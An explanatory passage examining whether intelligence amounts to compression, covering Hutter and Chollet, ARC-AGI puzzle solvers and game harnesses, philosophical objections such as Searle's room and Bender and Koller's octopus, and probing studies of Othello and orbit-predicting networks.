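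Compressing a corpus rewards fast learning only if the corpus keeps presenting new things to learn. An encyclopedia partly meets this condition, since each article introduces new names and facts but the grammar and style stay the same. Hutter's general claim is sound for an ideal compressor and a suitable sequence of tasks, but it doesn't follow that the compressed size of one gigabyte of Wikipedia indicates much about how quickly a system would learn something that isn't in Wikipedia.

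Chollet and Hutter are closer on priors than their slogans suggest. The Hutter Prize counts the length of the program, so built-in knowledge and slow learning both increase a contestant's total, much as priors (P) and experience (E) both appear in Chollet's denominator. But Hutter's total also includes the bits needed to encode everything that remains unpredictable, and in a large corpus those bits make up most of the total. Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task.

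The two views differ on systems that learn quickly because they have already learned a great deal. In a 2024 conversation with Chollet, Patel described how Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar and a dictionary, even though the language was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it. He agreed that larger models need fewer examples to pick up new patterns, because they have more building blocks to reuse, but only if the new patterns resemble those they have already learned.

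Under a sequential code for texts in that language, Gemini would score as a fast learner, whatever the source of the ability. Chollet's measure would divide the achievement by the enormous amount of relevant information the model already had. Both are legitimate things to measure. The first predicts how useful a system will be on tasks that resemble its training, and the second is meant to predict how well it will do on tasks that don't. Chollet told Patel that if life followed a fixed distribution, people could get by on memory without intelligence, just as some insects get by on behaviour that evolution has hard-coded. Patel replied that people also spend years drilling algebra before they can do calculus, and that we call this learning rather than memorising.

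### Why do people learn from so little?

Sutskever addressed the same question in his November 2025 interview with Patel, and his answers sound much like Chollet's. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said current models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every known programming problem and then generate more.

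A defender of the models could attribute the human advantage to priors, with evolution serving as pre-training. Sutskever thinks this may be true of movement and vision. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already have excellent eyesight, and he believes that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. Evolution is a poor explanation of people's ability to learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. That ability suggests to him that people "might have just better machine learning, period". In Chollet's terms, they would score highly in these subjects because both their priors (P) and their experience (E) are small.

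Part of the difference may lie outside prediction. Sutskever pointed out that learner drivers can tell at once, without a teacher, how badly they are driving, because they have a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. Today's usual reinforcement learning methods score a long attempt only at the end. In his view, a value function makes learning faster but doesn't make anything possible that wasn't already. The fast and slow learners in the table likewise reach the same final level at different times.

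He also described the superintelligence he hopes to build as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. That is very different from a finished system that has absorbed the world's text, though he didn't say he had given up the compression theory of learning. He acknowledged that human neurons may do more computation than people think, but he believes that either way the human advantage points to some principle of machine learning. He has opinions about what it is but declined to discuss them in detail.

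## Can a search for short programs produce fast learning?

A learner could compress a single new task instead of a fixed corpus. It would look for the shortest program that reproduces a few worked examples, then run that program on the unsolved case. If this worked, compression would produce the fast learning that Chollet asks for. Researchers have tried it on his puzzles.

### A puzzle measured in bits

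In 2019, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change (Case and Danger, 2026, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, and the rules use only "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest. The first set of puzzles is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute-force search can solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

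In an invented puzzle, three pairs of 10-by-10 grids show green outlines on a black background. In the second grid of each pair, the cells inside the outline have turned yellow, with 12 cells in the first pair, 9 in the second and 15 in the third. The solver writes programs in a language of 32 commands, so each command takes 5 bits. If one of the commands finds enclosed areas, the program "fill, enclosed areas, input, yellow" takes 20 bits. A program that lists the yellow cells needs 7 bits for each of the 36 cells, or 252 bits. Both programs reproduce the examples. On the test grid, the 20-bit program fills the outline, but the list changes nothing because it contains no cells from that grid.

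The rule's advantage depends on the programming language. If the language has no command for enclosed areas, the program has to define them. For example, it could spread inwards from the edge of the grid through every cell that isn't green, then keep the cells it never reached. Suppose this takes 40 commands, or 200 bits. The rule is still shorter than the list for all three examples together, but it is longer for the first example alone, where listing the 12 cells takes 84 bits.

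A language can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose the outlines in the examples all happen to be rectangles, and the language has a command for the inside of a rectangle but none for enclosed areas. The shortest program then fills rectangles. It also takes 20 bits, but leaves an L-shaped outline in the test grid empty. A solver whose language had both commands would find two equally short programs and could submit both answers, since ARC Prize allows two guesses per puzzle.

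Removing the command for enclosed areas lengthens the rule by 180 bits, which would be negligible for a gigabyte of text but is most of the list's length. The choice of commands therefore determines the answer, and it encodes the solver's prior knowledge.

### Finding the program

The command that shortens the rule also makes the rule possible to find by search. A computer can try all 32⁴, or about a million, sequences of four commands in seconds. There are about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 40 commands, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁴³ years.

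Sébastien Ferré's ARC solvers build a description in steps instead of trying every possibility. They describe grids as arrangements of parts, such as a rectangle on a background, and give priority to the refinements that most reduce the total description length. This search is efficient and produces models that people can read, but it can miss a rule whose first half doesn't shorten the description until the second half is added. In *MADIL* (2025), Ferré reports a score of 7 per cent in the 2024 ARC Prize contest.

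A learner can also extend its language. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues presented in 2021, alternates between solving tasks and looking for pieces that its solutions have in common. It adds a piece to its library when this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose 20 puzzles involved enclosed areas, and defining that idea took 200 bits. Defining it separately for each puzzle would take 4,000 bits, while defining it once and using it in 20 programs of 20 bits each would take about 600. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which pieces a new task will need. In one series of tasks, it learned to sort lists by first acquiring simpler functions, such as one that finds the nth largest number. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same program in the original commands would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

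Case and Danger's AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, with no neural network, to find the programs that best compress a puzzle. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search, which keeps many candidate programs instead of only the best. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that each method solves some puzzles the other misses. But people wrote the pattern-matchers, so part of the learning took place before AlexNot started on its first puzzle.

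### A network fitted to one puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes the most direct test of the idea, a system called CompressARC that was built to learn only from the puzzle it has to solve. Instead of searching through programs, CompressARC uses gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn by gradually adjusting numbers.

Liao and Gu start with a template for a program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program draws a set of random numbers z, and a small network turns z into probabilities for the colour of every cell. The program then uses corrections to make the known cells come out exactly right. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of z to minimise

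L = KL(distribution of z ‖ standard normal) + Σ log₂ 1/P(known cell)

The first term is the number of bits of information about the puzzle that z must contain, and the second is the number of bits needed for the corrections. The unknown cells don't count toward the loss, so the program can fill them in any way. Liao and Gu expect the shortest description of the known cells to fill in the rest correctly, because a regularity that saves bits in the examples will usually also hold in the answer.

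One of the puzzles shows a grid divided into boxes by light blue lines. In the answer, the corner boxes are black, the middle one is magenta and each side box has a colour that depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps, the network reproduced the light blue lines. After 350, it gave most of the boxes the right colours. By the end of training, only 4 of the 18 parts of z still carried information. They encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

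CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each. It solved 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles, but Liao and Gu had used those puzzles when designing the network. A U-Net, an ordinary image network, solved only 0.75 per cent when it was also trained on one puzzle at a time. Other systems that learned from more data did better. Mithil Vakde, who also works from the minimum description length principle, trained a small transformer from scratch on all the public puzzles without the test answers. The training, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

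| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | the puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | the puzzle itself | 20% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, reduced version | the test puzzles | 31% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | training and test puzzles | 40.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | training and test puzzles | 44% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | internet-scale data | 87.5% |

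The scores are only roughly comparable, because o3 faced a different set of puzzles and the systems differ in design. Liao and Gu also list a brute-force search through rules that solved 40 per cent of a private set of puzzles without any learning.

The web version of *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* presents CompressARC as evidence that lossless compression is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior". The system solves varied puzzles from two or three examples, which is remarkable for a network that starts from random weights. But compression wasn't its only advantage over the U-Net. Liao and Gu designed its layers by hand so that swapping colours or rotating a grid would make no difference by default, and they included operations that suit grid puzzles. These choices are equivalent to the 32 commands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of minimising description length.

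The loss also treats the length of the network's 76,000 weights as a constant. Liao and Gu assume that z and the corrections make up most of the program. This can't be right for a single puzzle, because three pairs of 10-by-10 grids take only about 2,000 bits to list cell by cell, while the weights would take 76,000 even at one bit each. CompressARC minimises the part of the description that varies, but the complete program is much longer than the puzzle.

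Its failures come from both the language and the search. The network can continue a pattern for a short distance but not a long one, which Liao and Gu attribute to its layers. In a puzzle where a pattern has to grow from the edge to the middle, it drew the first part correctly and guessed the centre. In some repeated runs of the puzzle with coloured boxes, gradient descent moved away from the short description during training, one of the four useful parts of z lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

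### Language models as guides

A language model that has read a great deal of code can propose a program for enclosed areas immediately. If it gives the right program a probability p, it will write that program about once in 1/p attempts, so a program with a code length of 20 bits takes about a million attempts, while one of 3 bits takes about eight. Better prediction of programs therefore shortens the search for them, so compressing a large corpus can help a system compress a new task quickly.

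Chollet similarly described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The programs are the model's own written chains of reasoning, and the language model guides the search. Many later solvers write code instead. In Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, several copies of an open language model write transformation programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and test them separately. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours with no internet access. Frieder credits many design and training choices together rather than any single one.

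Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score in the contest rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Among the general models on ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, at 95.8 per cent, and several models have reached 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Systems that start from little data remain far behind. Vakde's transformer scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But Faisal mentions a later 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard.

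In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Yoran, Zheng and colleagues asked language models for short programs more directly. A model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. The sequences came from text, audio, DNA and randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did badly on both the natural and artificial sequences. Yoran and colleagues then trained smaller models on artificial sequences paired with the programs that had produced them. These models compressed new sequences of the same kind better than earlier methods, but the improvement carried over poorly to real data.

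Those two models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about what current ones can do, but the difference between the tasks still matters. An ARC puzzle has no noise, and its designer started from a rule that people can state in a sentence. A recording of speech has no such rule, and a program that prints it exactly must include every unpredictable detail, so even an excellent model of speech would save only some of the bits. Training on random programs doesn't teach a model which regularities real recordings contain.

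### Games without examples

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives the solver no example pairs to compress. Its tasks are small games. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules, stated goal or list of objects. The player has to act to get any data. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, so pressing buttons at random lowers the score even if it eventually works.

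Minimising description length covers only part of this task. Suppose a player has opened a red door with a red key. "Keys open doors" and "keys open doors of their own colour" both fit the record. Trying the red key on a blue door would decide between them, but the record won't include that result until the player tries it. The player must also judge whether the test is worth an action, which depends on what the goal might be. The lever player who had only ever pulled L faced the same difficulty, but in that case the goal was known.

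Skill with given examples doesn't ensure skill in games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which supplies examples, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

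| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best frontier score had been 0.51 per cent at the launch in March. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for offline systems with a score of 72.56 per cent.

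Several successful players search for a program that reproduces what they have seen. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened, and uses it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent without this harness and 95.35 per cent with it. Part of the increase came from using more reasoning effort to replay the games that went badly and keeping the better score, but the model's weights did not change. The harness divides the work as Hutter does, between a learned model of the environment and a planner that uses it.

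Some models do something similar without special software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. Like DreamCoder, it made its own vocabulary, but it did so within a single game.

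Agents can also do well without writing programs. At the contest's first milestone in 2026, ARC Prize noted that Tufa Labs had the only winning entry whose agent wrote code. The other winners' agents picked an action at each step, and Tufa Labs attributed its own progress to better base models and the ability to process images. According to Faisal, the contest's first-place paper, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, presented a method that keeps the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code. The method stores everything in case it matters later, which fits Chollet's argument about the child, and uses the code to find what is relevant at the moment.

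### Does this satisfy Chollet?

Compressing a task comes much closer to meeting Chollet's demand than compressing a corpus does, because it rewards a system for what it can do with a few examples, and the data doesn't include the answer to the test case. CompressARC uses almost no experience in Chollet's sense, since it trains on a single puzzle, and its prior knowledge is mainly what Liao and Gu built into its layers. Its skill is also modest, with a score of 20 per cent.

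Chollet's formula gives no credit when the shortest program for the training also solves the test. This happens in the invented puzzle when the language has a command for enclosed areas, and CompressARC's successes depend on it. Taken literally, the formula would assign zero difficulty to many of the puzzles that Chollet designed to measure intelligence. He could correctly reply that finding the program is the difficult part, but his formula doesn't include that difficulty.

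The large models raise the opposite problem. Chollet's measure would score them much lower for their prior knowledge, yet they need less experience than people inside a new game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This counts against the view that such models can only retrieve stored templates, at least for games built from core knowledge. The models are still far less energy-efficient than people. Astra's best run through the games cost $18,817, while ARC Prize values the energy a person's brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

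ARC Prize does not regard the result as general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. People also designed the games around ideas they already had, so a model trained on human writing starts with most of the vocabulary it needs and can find the rules in a few attempts. If a task depended on an idea missing from that vocabulary, the solver would have to construct the definition itself, like the solver that had no command for enclosed areas. Each bit this definition adds to the program doubles the number of programs to try, unless the solver can find useful intermediate steps, as DreamCoder did with sorting. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to test tasks that require new ideas.

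## Can a system predict well without understanding?

A program that solves a puzzle gives people a rule they can read and check, but most predictors produce only predictions. An old objection holds that even perfect predictions wouldn't show that a system understands what it predicts. Philosophers argued for this objection using imaginary machines as examples, and researchers have since tested versions of it on neural networks.

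### The table, the room and the octopus

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

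If the programmers also stored the probability of every reply, the table would be the perfect model of text in Mahoney's argument about the Turing test. Given the table, the code for a conversation would be as short as possible, but the table would compress nothing overall because it is far longer than any data it could shorten. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's machine is therefore a counterexample to the claim that prediction is intelligence, but not to the claim that compression is, if the compressed size includes the program.

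Mahoney's benchmark and the Hutter Prize both count the size of the decompression program in the score. Mahoney limited his benchmark to one gigabyte partly because, with much more text, a program could estimate how likely a sentence is by counting how often it had occurred. People can judge a sentence they have never seen because they apply rules of grammar and meaning. A program small enough to build also has to use rules of some kind, because a rule can apply to many conversations without the separate entry for each one that a lookup table would need.

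However, a compact program doesn't necessarily understand what it predicts. A short program that prints the digits of π predicts them perfectly, but few people would say that it understands circles. John Searle made a similar point about language in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. When people pass him questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know what any of the characters meant.

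Searle's argument does not depend on the length of the rulebook, so compressing the rulebook would not answer it. It also does not depend on whether the rules are for predicting, planning or maximising reward. If Searle is right, his argument counts equally against AIXI, a chess engine and any other program. It is an objection to computational theories of mind in general and gives no special reason to doubt that intelligence is compression.

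In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them. To illustrate, they imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

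Unlike Block's table and Searle's room, the octopus predicts badly, and a compression test that included the message about the bear would have shown this. The example therefore supports the idea that good prediction requires understanding, and counts only against the claim that text is enough to learn from. Mahoney had suggested in 2006 that people can learn from words anything that can be tested in words. A blind person, for example, can say what colour the sky is because somebody told them. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which their training text covers along with small talk. Bender and Koller could reply that sensible advice still isn't a grasp of meaning, but their objection would then be closer to Searle's, because it could no longer rely on failures of performance.

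### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression usually occur together but deny that they are the same thing. On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected, one that helps to predict new cases. What the model predicts doesn't need to be stored separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding, which they call its "shadow". They contrast their view with that of the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who equated understanding with compression in 2018. He held that a person understands something to the extent that she can generate useful information about it from a shorter description.

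In Queloz and Beckmann's view, the stenographer who copied Brahe's planetary records into shorthand found the structure of Brahe's notation. The same shorthand might work on other texts in that notation, but no one could use it to predict where Venus will be next month. File compressors such as zip similarly exploit repeated strings without modeling what the strings are about. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because one can shorten the same data by grasping very different structures.

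Their example also answers the suggestion that Kepler's laws differ from shorthand only in how much they compress. Suppose each of Brahe's entries contains a 40-bit position and 200 bits of stock phrases about the instrument and the weather. Shorthand that cuts the phrases to 10 bits saves 190 bits per entry. If Kepler's laws predict the position so well that the remaining error takes only 5 bits, they save 35. The stenographer has compressed the records far more than Kepler has, but only Kepler has learned something about planets. A proponent can reply that the best compressor would use both methods and so would include Kepler's laws. That is true, but it doesn't help us interpret an ordinary compressor's score, which doesn't show where the savings came from.

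Wilkenfeld can also reply that he requires the information to be useful, and shorthand produces no new information about planets. His disagreement with Queloz and Beckmann is then mostly about whether to call the compact description the understanding itself or one of its effects. This matters for measurement because, if compression is only an effect, two systems could compress equally well but differ in what they understand.

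Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding so often takes the form of a few principles. People have to show others that they can be trusted, and they have to teach what they know, and both are easier with three laws than with a million parameters. Developers who train a network only for accurate prediction don't require it to do either, so it will probably develop what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to communicate. Researchers then have to look inside the network, or test it on something new, to find out which structure it has learned.

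### Better than people at guessing the next word

Mahoney thought that the problem of building a language model would be solved by any program that compressed his benchmark as well as a person could predict it. Small models may have reached that level before they could do much else. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token of a text, and in the other they judged how likely different tokens were, which let the researchers estimate a human perplexity. In both, people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model much worse than people at answering questions.

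The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because they don't practise guessing tokens. Mahoney also notes that they tend to overestimate the chance of rare events, which lengthens their code. But the models also did better than people in the guessing experiment, which didn't require anyone to state a probability.

A program can predict a detective story better overall than a reader who has solved the case. Suppose the story is 1,000 tokens long and ends with the culprit's name. The reader gives the name a probability of 0.8 and needs 0.3 bits to encode it. The program has no idea who did it, gives the name a probability of 1 in 40, and needs 5.3 bits. If the program's better knowledge of spelling, style and common phrases saves it 0.1 bits on each of the other 999 tokens, it still uses about 95 fewer bits than the reader in total.

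So a system can predict text as well as people do without understanding it as well as they do. This doesn't refute Sutskever, whose claim is about predicting very well. Once a model has learned everything about spelling and style, saving the 5 bits for the culprit's name is one of the few ways left to shorten the code. But average code length gives little indication of when a model has reached that point.

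In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models group concepts. They took categories from classic psychological studies in which people had judged, for example, how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. They grouped the same words by their embeddings, the internal values that models use to represent them. Their measure of compression combined the information needed to say which group an item belongs to with the detail lost by treating the group's members alike. The models' groups broadly matched human categories, but the models captured little of people's sense of which members are typical. By this measure, the models compressed more efficiently than people, whose categories seem to preserve distinctions that matter in particular situations.

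If human concepts are the standard, more compression accompanied less understanding in Shani and colleagues' study. However, they measured lossy grouping, which discards detail, whereas Hutter and Mahoney require a compressor to preserve all of it. The embeddings also represent words in isolation, but language models mostly process words in context. The result counts against a loose version of the thesis, that understanding means reducing things to fewer categories, more than it counts against the version supported by theorems.

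### A board inside the network

Othello-GPT is proponents' best-known evidence that prediction can produce a model of the world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained this network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The researchers did not give it a board or the rules. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal values, and the best probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered those values so that a probe would read a different board, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This showed that the network used the board information to make its predictions, much as a Leela chess network used its representation of future moves.

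Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Another group reported in 2024 that the network computes the board state with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover some situations. Even so, unlike Block's table, the network handles games it has never seen.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that uses the board should give them the same label. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike. The same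 transformer without the Othello training scored 0.708. Yet the Othello-trained network's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. This makes sense for a system trained to predict the next move, because such boards call for the same prediction. The boards may allow different moves later, but the network sees all the moves played so far each time it makes a prediction, so it can work out the differences then.

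Another of their experiments is more favourable to the network. They trained it to say which player had more pieces on the board, and it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the network without Othello training. So learning to predict moves had taught it a good deal about boards. The test with random labels may be too demanding, because a network that represents the board well could reasonably give similar boards the same label. That would lower its score for telling boards apart, but it doesn't explain why training didn't help it recognise identical ones.

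Networks had trouble with even simpler worlds. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares one of the tests to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. With two or three pads, networks that predicted the calls learned to treat the frog's position as what mattered. They did this less well with five pads, although every call they predicted was still legal.

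### Orbits without forces

Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding "the underlying reality" is easiest to test where we know that reality. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stayed still.

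They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the predictions followed. It found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When they gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a very simple learning method and repeated the procedure, they recovered Newton's law every time.

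The network may have failed because a planet's positions reveal little about its mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by showing the network two true forces from each test orbit, after which only the distance should have mattered. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it still produced a wrong law.

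A better defence is that learning about forces would not have helped the network predict its data. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull of the planets on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation. Kepler's laws therefore describe the data completely, and adding Newton's would not have shortened the code. Queloz and Beckmann similarly argue, from the history of astronomy, that Newton's laws compress more than Kepler's only when the data include phenomena such as moons, comets, tides and falling objects. On this view, the network learned what its task rewarded, and a broader task would have rewarded learning more.

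Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence for part of this defence. They first identified a problem in the original network, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate representation for each. The representations of neighbouring bins started out unrelated, and training only partly corrected this, so the network represented a circular orbit as a few blurred clouds of points. They trained new networks on exact coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many past positions each network received, and probed its internal values for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

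| Past positions visible | Fit of probe for forces (R²) | Fit of probe for ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 earlier positions in an orbit, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued it, as Kepler would have. Given only two, it couldn't fit an ellipse reliably and calculated forces instead. A network can therefore learn Newton's law from orbits, at least in the sense that a probe can read the forces from its internal values. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of whether the network could use those forces to learn a new task.

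The Keplerian network was also the better predictor, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between the networks by code length would have picked the one with the shallower account of planetary motion. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world. But even the shallower account shows some understanding, since Kepler's laws are a famous example of it and a network that discovers ellipses has done more than memorise positions.

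### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave identically but differ inside. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows everything the network can do. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, separate parts controlled separate features of the picture. The trained network split information about a single feature among several places and mixed it with information about other features.

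Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation and compare it to badly written software, in which the same instructions are copied across many files and improving one copy leaves the others unchanged. When the researchers varied individual weights, the Picbreeder network produced meaningful variations on the skull far more readily. They suspect that large language models have the same defect and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and continuing to learn, but their experiments used only tiny networks that each draw a single picture.

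The example is still a problem for measuring understanding by prediction. The planetary networks at least made different errors, but the two skull networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their predictions could distinguish them. A proponent can answer that the full description length includes the network, and a network that stores the same information several times should take longer to describe than one that stores it once. This is a good reply for the two-part code, but the usual cross-entropy loss measures only the predictions.

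### Right once and right every time

People often judge understanding by whether someone can handle small changes to a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 18 models, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question repeatedly. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

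The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but on average they solved 85.8 per cent of the families consistently. Some drop is inevitable when more answers have to be right. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it would get four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent of the time. The benchmark also started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

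The kind of error is more informative. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that someone who understands a subject makes errors in a pattern that reflects the limits of their model, while someone who doesn't makes erratic ones. By that test the results are mixed. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, which suggests that the models often misperceive the picture rather than misunderstand the question. Additional reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. But a model that answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next is erratic in the way that makes teachers doubt a student's understanding. Kelly and colleagues found that the best models, given several tries, solved at least one question in every family, so they lacked consistency rather than basic ability.

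### Competence, or something more?

Some philosophers hold that understanding a subject means being good at it in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Queloz and Beckmann attribute views of this kind to Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus. They think instead that understanding is a mental model that explains such robust competence, and that we look for it because nobody can test a person in every situation. On either view, experiments can provide evidence of understanding. Othello networks succeeded in counting pieces, which is evidence of robust competence, but they had trouble using the board for a new task, which is evidence against it. Accurate prediction of familiar data is therefore only partial evidence of understanding on these views, and the compression thesis needs to specify that the data must be varied and new.

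Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that a system that only predicts and compresses can imitate understanding but doesn't have it. Their example is a student who gives the right answer but can't say why it is right. A student who understands can derive the answer from a theorem, defend it against objections and explain any change of mind. Wang and Ji regard these as conditions for a kind of existence rather than as skills. But researchers can test whether a system gives reasons and remains consistent, and to that extent Wang and Ji are asking for a broader competence.

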